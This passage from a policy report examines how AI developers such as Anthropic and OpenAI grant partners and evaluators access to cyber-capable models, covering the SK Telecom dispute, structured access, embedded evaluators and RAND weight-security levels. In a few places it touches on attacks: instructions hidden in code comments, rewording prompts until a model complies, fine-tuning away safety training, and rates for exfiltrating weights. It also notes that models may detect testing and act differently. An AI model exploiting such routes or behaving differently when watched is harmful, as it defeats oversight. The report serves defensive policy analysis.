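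When OpenAI launched its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, individuals could qualify by verifying their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI reserved its more permissive models for a smaller group. Like Anthropic, it tries to establish who the user is and whether the work is legitimate defence. These checks are well suited to keeping out criminals, but they reveal less about whether an honest company's network is secure.

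After granting access, a developer can monitor far more than an arms supplier can. An inspector may see a missile once a year, while the developer's servers handle every request. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and responses for 30 days for safety monitoring. If it discovers a stolen login in that time, it can review the thief's prompts and the model's responses.

Thirty days of records would have covered the two weeks or more for which outsiders are known to have used Mythos Preview through a contractor, but they would not cover all of a longer operation. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described to US senators lasted more than six weeks, so by the end of a similar campaign against Mythos the earliest records would be gone.

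Some partners don't want Anthropic to hold any of their data, which is reasonable for security work. Their prompts may contain a bank's source code and a list of its unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into Anthropic. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system keeps prompts and responses on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. Until that system is available, eligible security customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic later learns of a leak, it will have no stored conversations from those customers to search. They may be among its most careful partners, but the arrangement depends on them noticing a break-in themselves.

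Logs also can't show who was at the keyboard, even though they record every use of the model. Serial number checks on weapons have the opposite weakness, because inspectors can establish where a weapon is but learn little about how its owner uses it.

### The criteria and the developers' checks compared

The conditions that the two companies publish match NDP-1 unevenly:

| NDP-1 criterion | Closest check by an AI developer | What has no published counterpart |
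|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access | A foreign policy test for the other tiers |
| Military security | Tests of a model's dangerous abilities before release | An estimate of the damage if this partner lost it |
| Protection equal to the supplier's own | Secure logins and weekly key replacement; background checks and company-controlled devices in the higher tiers | A standard of equal protection; on-site surveys |
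| Benefit at least equal to the value released | The applicant describes its work | A comparison of the benefit with the risk |
| Limitation to what is necessary | Separate cyber and biology schemes, three cyber tiers, limits on users | Very little |

Developers do best on limitation, because adjusting safeguards for each customer is much easier than rebuilding an aircraft.

Foreign policy is the criterion a company is least able to apply, because companies have no intelligence service and no authority to decide how the United States should treat an ally. A company could leave this criterion to the government, but it would then need to know which partners the government wants to review, how long the review will take and what happens if the government rejects a partner.

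The missing standard of protection matters more for leak and loss. Requiring "substantially the same" protection as Anthropic's own would be excessive for a partner that has only logins, since Anthropic can cancel those, but right for a partner that holds weights. In either case someone would have to verify the protection, because a company's attestation that it uses secure logins is only a promise. The disclosure committee treats a signed agreement as evidence that the signer intends to comply, and sends a team to check whether it can.

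A developer could not inspect hundreds of companies in person before each launch, but it could inspect the few partners whose failure would do the most damage and ask the rest for an independent security audit. It could also easily consider the benefit of giving a partner the stronger model. Applicants that already describe their work could explain why a less capable model would not be enough, and the developer could weigh their answers against the risk.

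### SK Telecom

In early June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos so that they could find and fix software flaws. One was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. *SKT, '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류···'삼전·하이닉스'와 동승* (강, 2026), published on 4 June, reports that Samsung, the chipmaker SK hynix and the Korea Internet & Security Agency were also taking part.

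Shortly after the expansion, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* relayed this account from the magazine Wired, which had identified the company. The export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came days later, after a separate dispute.

The Washington Post, citing two anonymous White House officials, also reported a disagreement about procedure. According to a summary of the Post's account in Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, Anthropic submitted 111 names to the government for approval and later added 50 more without promptly telling the government. The White House found the Korean carrier while checking the additional names. The total of 161 is close to the number in Anthropic's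 announcement, but the summary does not establish that they describe the same organisations. It also does not mention any law that required Anthropic to seek approval.

SK Telecom denied the allegation, saying that the anonymous claims "lack verified facts" and that it had no ties to China. Its own filings show some small ties. In 2024 it earned about $1.9 million in China and employed seven people there. It formed a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2004, and its 2025 filing with US regulators still listed an investment of about $17 million in that venture. It once owned about 6.6% of China Unicom itself but sold the stake in 2009.

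The stronger argument for the White House is that the parent company, SK Group, has other businesses with extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy, which could give Beijing some leverage over the group. But SK hynix belongs to the same group and got Mythos in the same expansion, and neither account mentions a request to end its access. If the White House objected because of SK Group, it would have needed a reason to treat the two companies differently.

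NDP-1 would have divided the dispute into questions that somebody could answer.

On foreign policy, South Korea is a US treaty ally, and a safer Korean phone network also serves American interests. The White House can judge foreign policy better than Anthropic can, so its objection deserved weight. But under the exception template, an official cannot pass the criterion just by asserting that a country cooperates, and it seems fair that "suspected links with China" should not be enough to fail it. The White House would have had to specify the link and whether it involved the carrier, the group or particular employees.

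Glasswing partners used Mythos without holding its weights, and Anthropic could end their access at once, so a loss would have done less damage to military security than if they had held the weights. About 100 cybersecurity professionals later argued against the export order, writing that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, similar tools were available elsewhere, and a leak through SK Telecom would have given China less than the White House feared.

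Security was probably the carrier's weakest point, and that weakness had little to do with its business in China. In April 2025 SK Telecom disclosed that hackers had stolen SIM card data on about 23 million subscribers, nearly its whole customer base. South Korean investigators traced the first infections to 2021. A company that missed intruders for years might also miss one using its Mythos login. The reported White House objection did not mention this breach. A survey team would have asked what SK Telecom had repaired since, which staff would use Mythos, and whether anyone at the group's Chinese businesses could access those employees' accounts.

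The benefit was real, since a carrier that has suffered such a breach needs a tool that finds flaws. Anthropic also had a commercial interest. SK Telecom was an early investor, and its chief executive told reporters on 10 June that it had recently put in more money (안, 2026, *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것"*). Its stake had a book value of 3.505 trillion won, more than $2 billion, at the end of June (전, 2026, *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*). A stake that large gives SK Telecom a strong reason to protect Anthropic's model, but also makes it an awkward partner for Anthropic to refuse. Under US disclosure practice, economic benefit alone does not justify sharing a secret, and a developer could adopt the same rule for its shareholders.

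The reported choice was whether or not to give SK Telecom access to Mythos. Pentagon officials would have looked for a more limited request they could approve. SK Telecom might have received a less capable model with reduced safeguards, or Mythos for a few named employees on company-controlled devices.

The Pentagon's directive also forbids officials to make or imply a commitment before the disclosure decision, so that no foreign government gets a false impression of what it will receive. Under that rule, SK Telecom could not have publicised access that it was about to lose. The secrecy afterwards also hurt uninvolved companies. Before Wired named SK Telecom, its two main rivals felt obliged to issue denials of their own. One of them, LG Uplus, uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its networks, and pointed out that it had never applied for Mythos.

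Anthropic kept working with SK Telecom. On 17 June it opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry that listed SK Telecom among its local partners. This suggests that the allegation did not persuade Anthropic, although it also had a reason to stay on good terms with SK Telecom, which is one of its investors.

The White House may have had intelligence that it could not publish. NDP-1 allows officials to keep the analysis behind a refusal secret, but it requires them to record a summary of their reasons. Disputed exceptions go to a committee whose members have the clearance to read the evidence and challenge it.

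## Choosing a form of access

A developer that doubts a partner's security can give the partner a weaker model, or keep the stronger model on its own servers and limit what the partner can do with it. For example, a phone company that wants to fix its software could receive a list of flaws that Mythos found, without querying Mythos itself. The company would still get most of what it needed, and a thief who broke into its network would find much less to steal.

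### From finished outputs to a copy of the weights

Most arrangements take one of five forms:

| Form of access | What the partner can do | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Finished outputs only | Receive results, such as patches, from a task the developer has defined | The results, and more runs of the same task until the developer cancels the login |
| Restricted API | Send its own requests, within limits on subject, purpose or volume | Answers within the same limits |
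| Full API | Send almost any request, with few safeguards | Most of what the model can do, until the developer cancels the key |
| Fine-tuning or inspection on the developer's machines | Train the model further on chosen examples, or study its internal workings, without taking a copy | Use of the modified version, or the partner's findings, but no copy of the model |
| A copy of the weights | Run, change and copy the model anywhere | The whole model, permanently |

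The form of access and the strength of the model are separate choices. Giving a partner patches from Mythos may well be safer than giving it the weights of a weaker model, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

Fine-tuning can undo a developer's safeguards even when the partner never receives the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The developer can at least detect this and withdraw the modified version, neither of which would be possible if the partner had retrained a copy on its own machines.

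### Structured access

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the theory behind keeping a model's weights private while letting others use the model. OpenAI was already doing this with its GPT-3 models, which it offered only through a website and an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared that people would use them for mass disinformation.

Shevlane points out that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can inspect and copy, and it does useful work when run on the right computer. A developer can therefore let others use the model for certain purposes without giving them the file.

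Earlier debates about responsible publication had mostly asked which information to publish. Shevlane gives three reasons why this works badly for AI models:

- No amount of information allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the code that produces its replies, because these were often offensive. Users either got no replies at all or found substitute code online and got all of them.
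- A developer can't take information back if the risk turns out to be greater than it thought.
- Recipients can pass information on to people the developer would never have chosen.

An interface avoids these problems if the developer has two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, and they can be applied inside or outside the model. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could strip medical text from the training data, or just turn away users who want a diagnosis tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. These are much easier to enforce on the developer's servers than on a user's computer, where Shevlane calls structured access "an uphill struggle".

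Shevlane also criticises weakening a model instead of controlling access to it. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only smaller versions of GPT-2, which it thought would write less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else. This is a good reason to give a partner with one narrow, legitimate task the strong model through an interface limited to that task, as long as the model's weights stay secure.

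Structured access has other limits. Shevlane suggested that quotas on requests could prevent users from copying a model through its answers. But a quota on each account achieves little when a company can open thousands of accounts, as Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude show. A developer also has to build and run the service, which may be too expensive for a university laboratory. Shevlane's remedy is a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who can use what.

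### The gradient of release

A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the choices in order of openness, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Its six levels are fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or chat service, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open release that includes components such as the training data. Outsiders can audit a more open system more easily, but its developer has less control over the risks.

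Solaiman treats gating, or restricting access to selected people, as a separate decision. A developer can gate either an API or a download. With an API it can later revoke access, but gating a download is "unreliable as a technical mechanism", because researchers share files within their circles and the developer can't watch them do it. Meta's gated LLaMA weights leaked the month after the paper appeared. Solaiman cites an earlier leak from 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before the planned release of the weights, which leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still thinks gating is worthwhile because it makes sharing harder.

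An API can also reveal more than the developer intends. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the GPT-3 models it sold through its API, but outsiders worked them out with a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research group.

Solaiman's levels and Shevlane's controls still describe what developers do, but Solaiman's gradient places each system at the level of its original release, and Anthropic now offers one model at several levels at once. It sells the model as Fable and Mythos, gives some customers only the model's findings, and gives a few evaluators access beyond the interface. The developer therefore has to decide which level of access each partner gets.

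### Matching the access to the defender

For cybersecurity, Ee and co-authors (2025) proposed a process for making that decision. It has six steps:

1. Assess the model's hacking abilities. They suggest a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. If a model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should go by the 5. It should also consider what others could add to the model with tools and fine-tuning.
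2. Set a goal, such as reducing the flaws in widely used open-source software.
3. Assess the possible defenders by how securely they could use the model and how much other people depend on them.
4. Choose how restrictive to be.
5. Plan the policies and support that will get defenders to use the model.
6. Build the technical controls, including identity checks and monitoring.

The fourth step offers three approaches, which a developer can combine. Promote Access suits low-risk abilities. The developer releases them widely, perhaps even as open weights, and encourages defenders to adopt them through early access or subsidies. Manage Access suits medium-risk abilities and usually involves tiers. In one example, makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw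 is real, but not to plan a campaign against a specific target. Everyone else gets the model with ordinary safeguards.

Deny by Default is for the most dangerous abilities, such as those that would give a criminal gang the skills of a state. A few closely monitored defenders still get access. The paper favours defenders under all three approaches because attackers can get similar tools elsewhere, so a ban on everyone would mainly keep the tools from people who obey it. Even a narrow release can protect many people if the developer chooses the recipients well, since one software company's patch protects all its customers.

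In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt support the strategy but doubt that access alone is enough. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and many defenders lack the staff to integrate it into their work. A hospital may also be unable to install every patch because its systems have to run all day. A cheaper model may be more useful to such a partner than the strongest one, regardless of the security risk.

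They also point out that limiting a model to a few defenders makes those defenders attractive targets. Ee and co-authors likewise describe the companies in their top tier as high-value targets for states. A developer that uses such a tier is assuming that these companies' better security will outweigh the extra attacks. The contractor leak of Mythos Preview shows that security can also fail at the developer's own suppliers.

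The process is least satisfactory for water utilities, schools and hospitals, which matter a great deal but often have poor security. For the most capable models, Ee and co-authors suggest a service that could help such organisations. The model's owner, perhaps a government, would keep almost all access to itself and test other organisations' defences on their behalf. A hospital, for example, would receive a report but no login to the model.

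### Findings without prompts

Partners can benefit from a model's outputs without being able to run the model. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of the structure of COVID-19 proteins, but did not build an interface for them to run the model themselves.

Anthropic applied the same idea to hacking skills on 21 August 2026, when it began running the scans in Claude Security, its tool for finding flaws in code, on Mythos 5. Any customer on its Enterprise plan could use them:

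1. An administrator switches the tool on, and a user selects a body of code.
2. Mythos scans the code and returns a list of findings. Each has a standard category for the type of flaw, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix.
3. The user can open a coding tool to work on the fix, but that tool runs on whichever models the customer already has. The scan gives no wider access to Mythos.
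4. A person has to approve every patch.

The products that security companies are building on Mythos work in a similar way, and Anthropic and its partners check that the model keeps to its task.

Without a place to type requests, a user can't keep rewording one until the model complies, which is the easiest way to misuse a model. The user also can't ask Mythos for an exploit or direct it at a bank. Someone who steals a Claude Security login gets scans rather than Mythos itself, and a company that wanted to distill Mythos would collect only findings and patches, without the reasoning that distillers value most.

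The findings are still sensitive. A user learns each flaw's location, type and severity, and the suggested fix shows which lines are wrong. An attacker could give that information to another model and ask for an exploit. The findings do little harm if the user owns the code and can repair it. But many companies use the same open-source libraries, so a flaw in one customer's code may exist in thousands of other organisations. Anthropic says the scans are for code the customer owns, but its announcement does not explain how it checks ownership. A dishonest employee might submit a popular library and keep the results.

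The user also controls the code that Mythos reads, and could hide instructions to the model in the comments, which are notes programmers write for other people. The fixed format of the results limits what would come back, though a suggested patch is itself code and leaves some room for other output. A competitor could also measure how good Mythos is by planting known flaws and counting how many the scan finds.

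Anthropic's judgement that output-only access carries much lower risk is plausible, but the announcement includes no tests of it. The main drawback for honest users is that they can't ask follow-up questions, such as whether two minor flaws add up to a serious one. Teams that attack systems with permission need to ask such questions constantly, so they still have to apply for Mythos itself through Anthropic's verification programme.

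### What safety evaluators need

Unlike a customer, who needs a model to do a job, a safety evaluator needs to find out what it does when things go wrong. Evaluators may therefore need a version without safeguards, and often internal data as well.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026 with API access and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged, partly from what Anthropic had shared, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Better access to the model would not have made the tasks harder, but more internal evidence from Anthropic could have compensated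 for how easy they were.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do serious harm before release, inside the company that built it. The risk also depends on that company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may detect that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

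Developers had begun giving evaluators more access before that. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their full reasoning. Distillers want that reasoning, so they have a reason to steal it from an evaluator with this kind of access.

Attackers have targeted evaluators. In March 2026 somebody stole an API key from METR and used up a substantial amount of credit, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. The key worked only for public models. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A developer can reduce this risk by having evaluators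 work in its own offices on its own machines, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six people had received company hardware and a place to work, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the METR team publishes.

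METR had worked under stricter terms before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, though it could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication.

The new terms let METR see much more evidence but not publish much more of it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust, because METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended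 on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed a separate scope with each. The details below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

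| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control; six people for four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
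| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |

Transluce's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI gives Transluce's staff access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and to the models' full reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member in advance and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI can request redactions to the public report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version.

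Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's narrower terms reduce the risk of leak and loss, because an evaluator who can see only one training run can't leak the others. But they also let OpenAI, the company being evaluated, choose what the evaluators examine.

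Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even Anthropic's version does not amount to oversight, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but friendships can also affect judgement. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to deny it access, since it has published findings that Anthropic's own reports would probably have left out.

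### Researchers whom the tiers leave out

In all of these schemes, the developer decides who gets access. It tends to prefer organisations it knows and can check, so an independent researcher with the right skills but no institution may not get access. Ee and co-authors acknowledge this drawback of restrictive access. Foreign researchers have a further disadvantage because their governments may not get access either. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reportedly did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

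Solaiman objects more broadly that large AI companies, mostly in Western countries, already decide how systems used around the world behave. If they also choose who may examine those systems, problems that affect people elsewhere may go unnoticed.

Shevlane replies that handing out the software would not distribute power, because a person who downloads a model can use it but has no say in how anyone else does. The main beneficiaries may also be those who are already powerful, just as handcuffs are more useful to the police than to the people they arrest. To give the public a say, governments would have to regulate decisions about access. This is a good answer to the claim that open release makes society more equal, but it does not help a researcher who wants to check a company's safety claims.

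Other proposals would help more. Shevlane suggests governments could require developers to give outside researchers some minimum level of access. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. The researcher could be anywhere in the world and would never hold the weights, but would have to trust the developer to run the program honestly. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends standard rules for granting access and suggests the US National AI Research Resource could set them. That would make decisions more consistent for Americans, but a researcher abroad would still depend on an American institution. *MAIAM* would put regulators in charge of the access tiers and make auditors a separate class with access across the upper tiers. No such system exists yet for the strongest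 models, and an auditor's chances of getting access would depend on which country's regulator ran it.

Much research does not need the strongest model. Researchers can study bias, or how training changes a model, using models whose weights anyone can download. These models are less useful for studying dangerous abilities that only the strongest models have.

Excluded researchers would also benefit if those with access published more. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are still too unsettled to rely on the private judgement of approved evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, made the related point about Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests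 matter as well as access. If METR publishes a test, a researcher with no special access can run it on a public model to check whether the method is sound, but can't do the same with evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

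## Securing model weights that partners hold

Most partners can use a model without holding its weights, but some need a copy on their own premises. Classified networks and submarines have no link to the developer's servers. A government may want the model in a national data centre so that no foreign company can switch it off. A cloud company that resells a model usually runs it on its own machines, so it hosts the weights even if its contract forbids reading them.

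OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Later that year Google began selling its Gemini models on hardware that customers can run in their own buildings with no internet connection. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on a restricted part of Amazon's cloud, which is a milder case because Amazon hosts the weights and the agencies using the model only log in.

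Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, argue for air-gapped models, which run on networks cut off from all others. They are concerned that users expose secrets by sending them to a company's cloud. Running the model on the partner's own isolated network solves that problem for the partner, but the developer must then rely on the partner's security to protect its weights.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

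The usual reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and co-authors wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. They interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and collected evidence of past attacks.

"Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Seven involve physical access, from planting a device to a military takeover. Five work through people, for example by bribery or extortion, and five are specific to AI, including distillation. Attackers can also run unauthorised code (four ways), abuse logins (four), break the access control system itself (four) or go around it (three). Three more ways involve eavesdropping and similar tricks, and three involve attacks through suppliers. One way around access control is to find another, less secure copy of the weights, and a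 careless partner would hold such a copy.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill and defines a security level (SL) to stop each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target they can find | Encrypted weights, a log of who opened them, a second proof of identity at login |
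| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, a search for stray copies, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies that even authorised staff cannot read directly; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | Separate machines for weights, encryption in use, hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
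| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network or sealed devices, armed guards, nobody alone with the system; eight independent layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. RAND judged that eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. At SL4 the developer builds critical protections into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software, and it needs a security team of about 100 people. RAND doubted that a standard cloud service could meet SL4, because the developer's machines would need at least a separate room.

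The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore educated guesses about what would work, and RAND offers them as a guide rather than a standard.

### Revisions since 2024

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that companies could now build SL5 facilities with proven technology if they used them only to run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins them with links that carry data in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. Operators have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits would annoy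 most customers but could suit a defence ministry, and RAND recommends the design for national security and emergency services. RAND proposes a detailed design and a prototype as the next step, so partners can't buy such a facility yet.

Training and research are harder to isolate because staff constantly change the software. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from an industry task force, to make SL5 possible for AI companies by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main safeguard is the weight enclave, an isolated area in a single building where only approved code can run. Anything too large for the enclave's outgoing link has to leave on encrypted physical media.

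Protecting the weights doesn't stop a partner from giving away the ideas behind a model, which a person can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the security levels to these ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. A partner's engineers may learn some of the ideas just by installing the model.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Protection varies a lot between companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to stopping crime syndicates and insiders (SL3), while others have made no public commitment on security. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with this finding because the people who leaked those weights had been given them. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of good security,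 because a state that stole weights would hide it.

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 task force said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that allows this does not meet SL2.

Anthropic has published more detail than most. Its current protections follow its ASL-3 standard, which is designed to stop most attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside rating, quotes the list of these attackers, which includes organised criminals, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. ASL-3 is therefore close to SL3, except that it doesn't cover these insiders, who are the people best placed to steal the weights.

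The gap matters more when another company hosts the model. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider includes someone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Some technicians at a cloud host could fit that description, and Anthropic doesn't choose them.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this recommendation if other developers don't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that a developer bound by burdensome rules might fall behind competitors that ignore them.

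In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, judging by what it expected from future models. Its security plans are less advanced. In May Anthropic wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed part of its research on extreme security to work on more ordinary improvements. This order was probably sensible, since a thief will use the easiest way in. But it means a partner asking for Anthropic's best weights can't assume that even Anthropic could protect them from a determined state.

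Developers publish little about the security they require of hosts and government customers. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate level for either. At security level 3 (SL3) and above, RAND's benchmark requires any supplier that could access sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

### Protecting a copy on someone else's machine

The easiest protection is to make fewer copies. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy. A partner's site has its own administrators, so the developer should count them towards the same limit.

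Two-person control means nobody can do certain things alone. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and at SL5, nobody can interact with the system without another authorised person present. For a partner's copy, one of the two could work for the developer. A bribed technician at the partner would then need an accomplice at the developer.

Encryption in use deals with a more basic problem. Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to work on them, and an administrator may be able to read its memory at that point. Confidential computing closes this gap with a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read. With a partner it could work like this:

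1. The chip generates a secret key that never leaves it.
2. It sends the developer a signed statement of which chip it is and which code it is running. This is called attestation.
3. If both are on the approved list, the developer sends weights that only this chip can decrypt.
4. The approved code runs the model and releases only its answers.

Confidential inference can hide a customer's data from the company running the model, and it can also hide the model from its host, according to a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A partner with its own copy of the model needs the second protection.

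Binding the decryption key to approved hardware makes a stolen file useless on any other machine. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one attempt to standardise this, the Weight Custody Manifest from the security company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips, so it showed how the rules would work but did not test whether the hardware could enforce them.

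Physical attack is the main weakness of all these methods. Thiergart and colleagues note that the security claims for commercial AI chips don't cover it, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection. A developer can guard its own chips, but a partner's staff can open the machines they hold. Arms makers fit anti-tamper devices to exported weapons for the same reason. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware to protect weights at national security sites where trusted execution environments aren't enough. In 2024, RAND suggested a similar sealed device that could run and fine-tune a model but never output its weights. RAND knew of nobody who had built one.

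### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are unusual secrets because they are so big. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. A slow outgoing connection can therefore protect the weights even after an attacker has broken in.

Copying a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) over a link capped at 1 megabit per second would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The same copy would take about two hours over an uncapped gigabit link.

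The thief may not need the whole file. A model often works well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which would halve a file that stores 8 bits per weight and shorten the theft to 46 days. Part of a model may also be useful by itself. RAND advises developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would shorten the theft to nine days.

RAND's own limits are much tighter than this link:

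| Limit on outgoing data | Average rate for a 1 TB model | Time to copy all of it | Time to copy a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link capped at 1 megabit per second | 1,000 kilobits per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 2.5 kilobits per second | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 13 kilobits per second | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 152 kilobits per second | 20 months | 2 months |

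The SL3 limit is the lowest because it applies only to researchers who run their own code on the weights and doesn't count ordinary answers to users. The SL4 limit covers every network connection. SL5 allows more data than SL4 for a model of this size, but several people must review and approve whatever leaves the isolated network.

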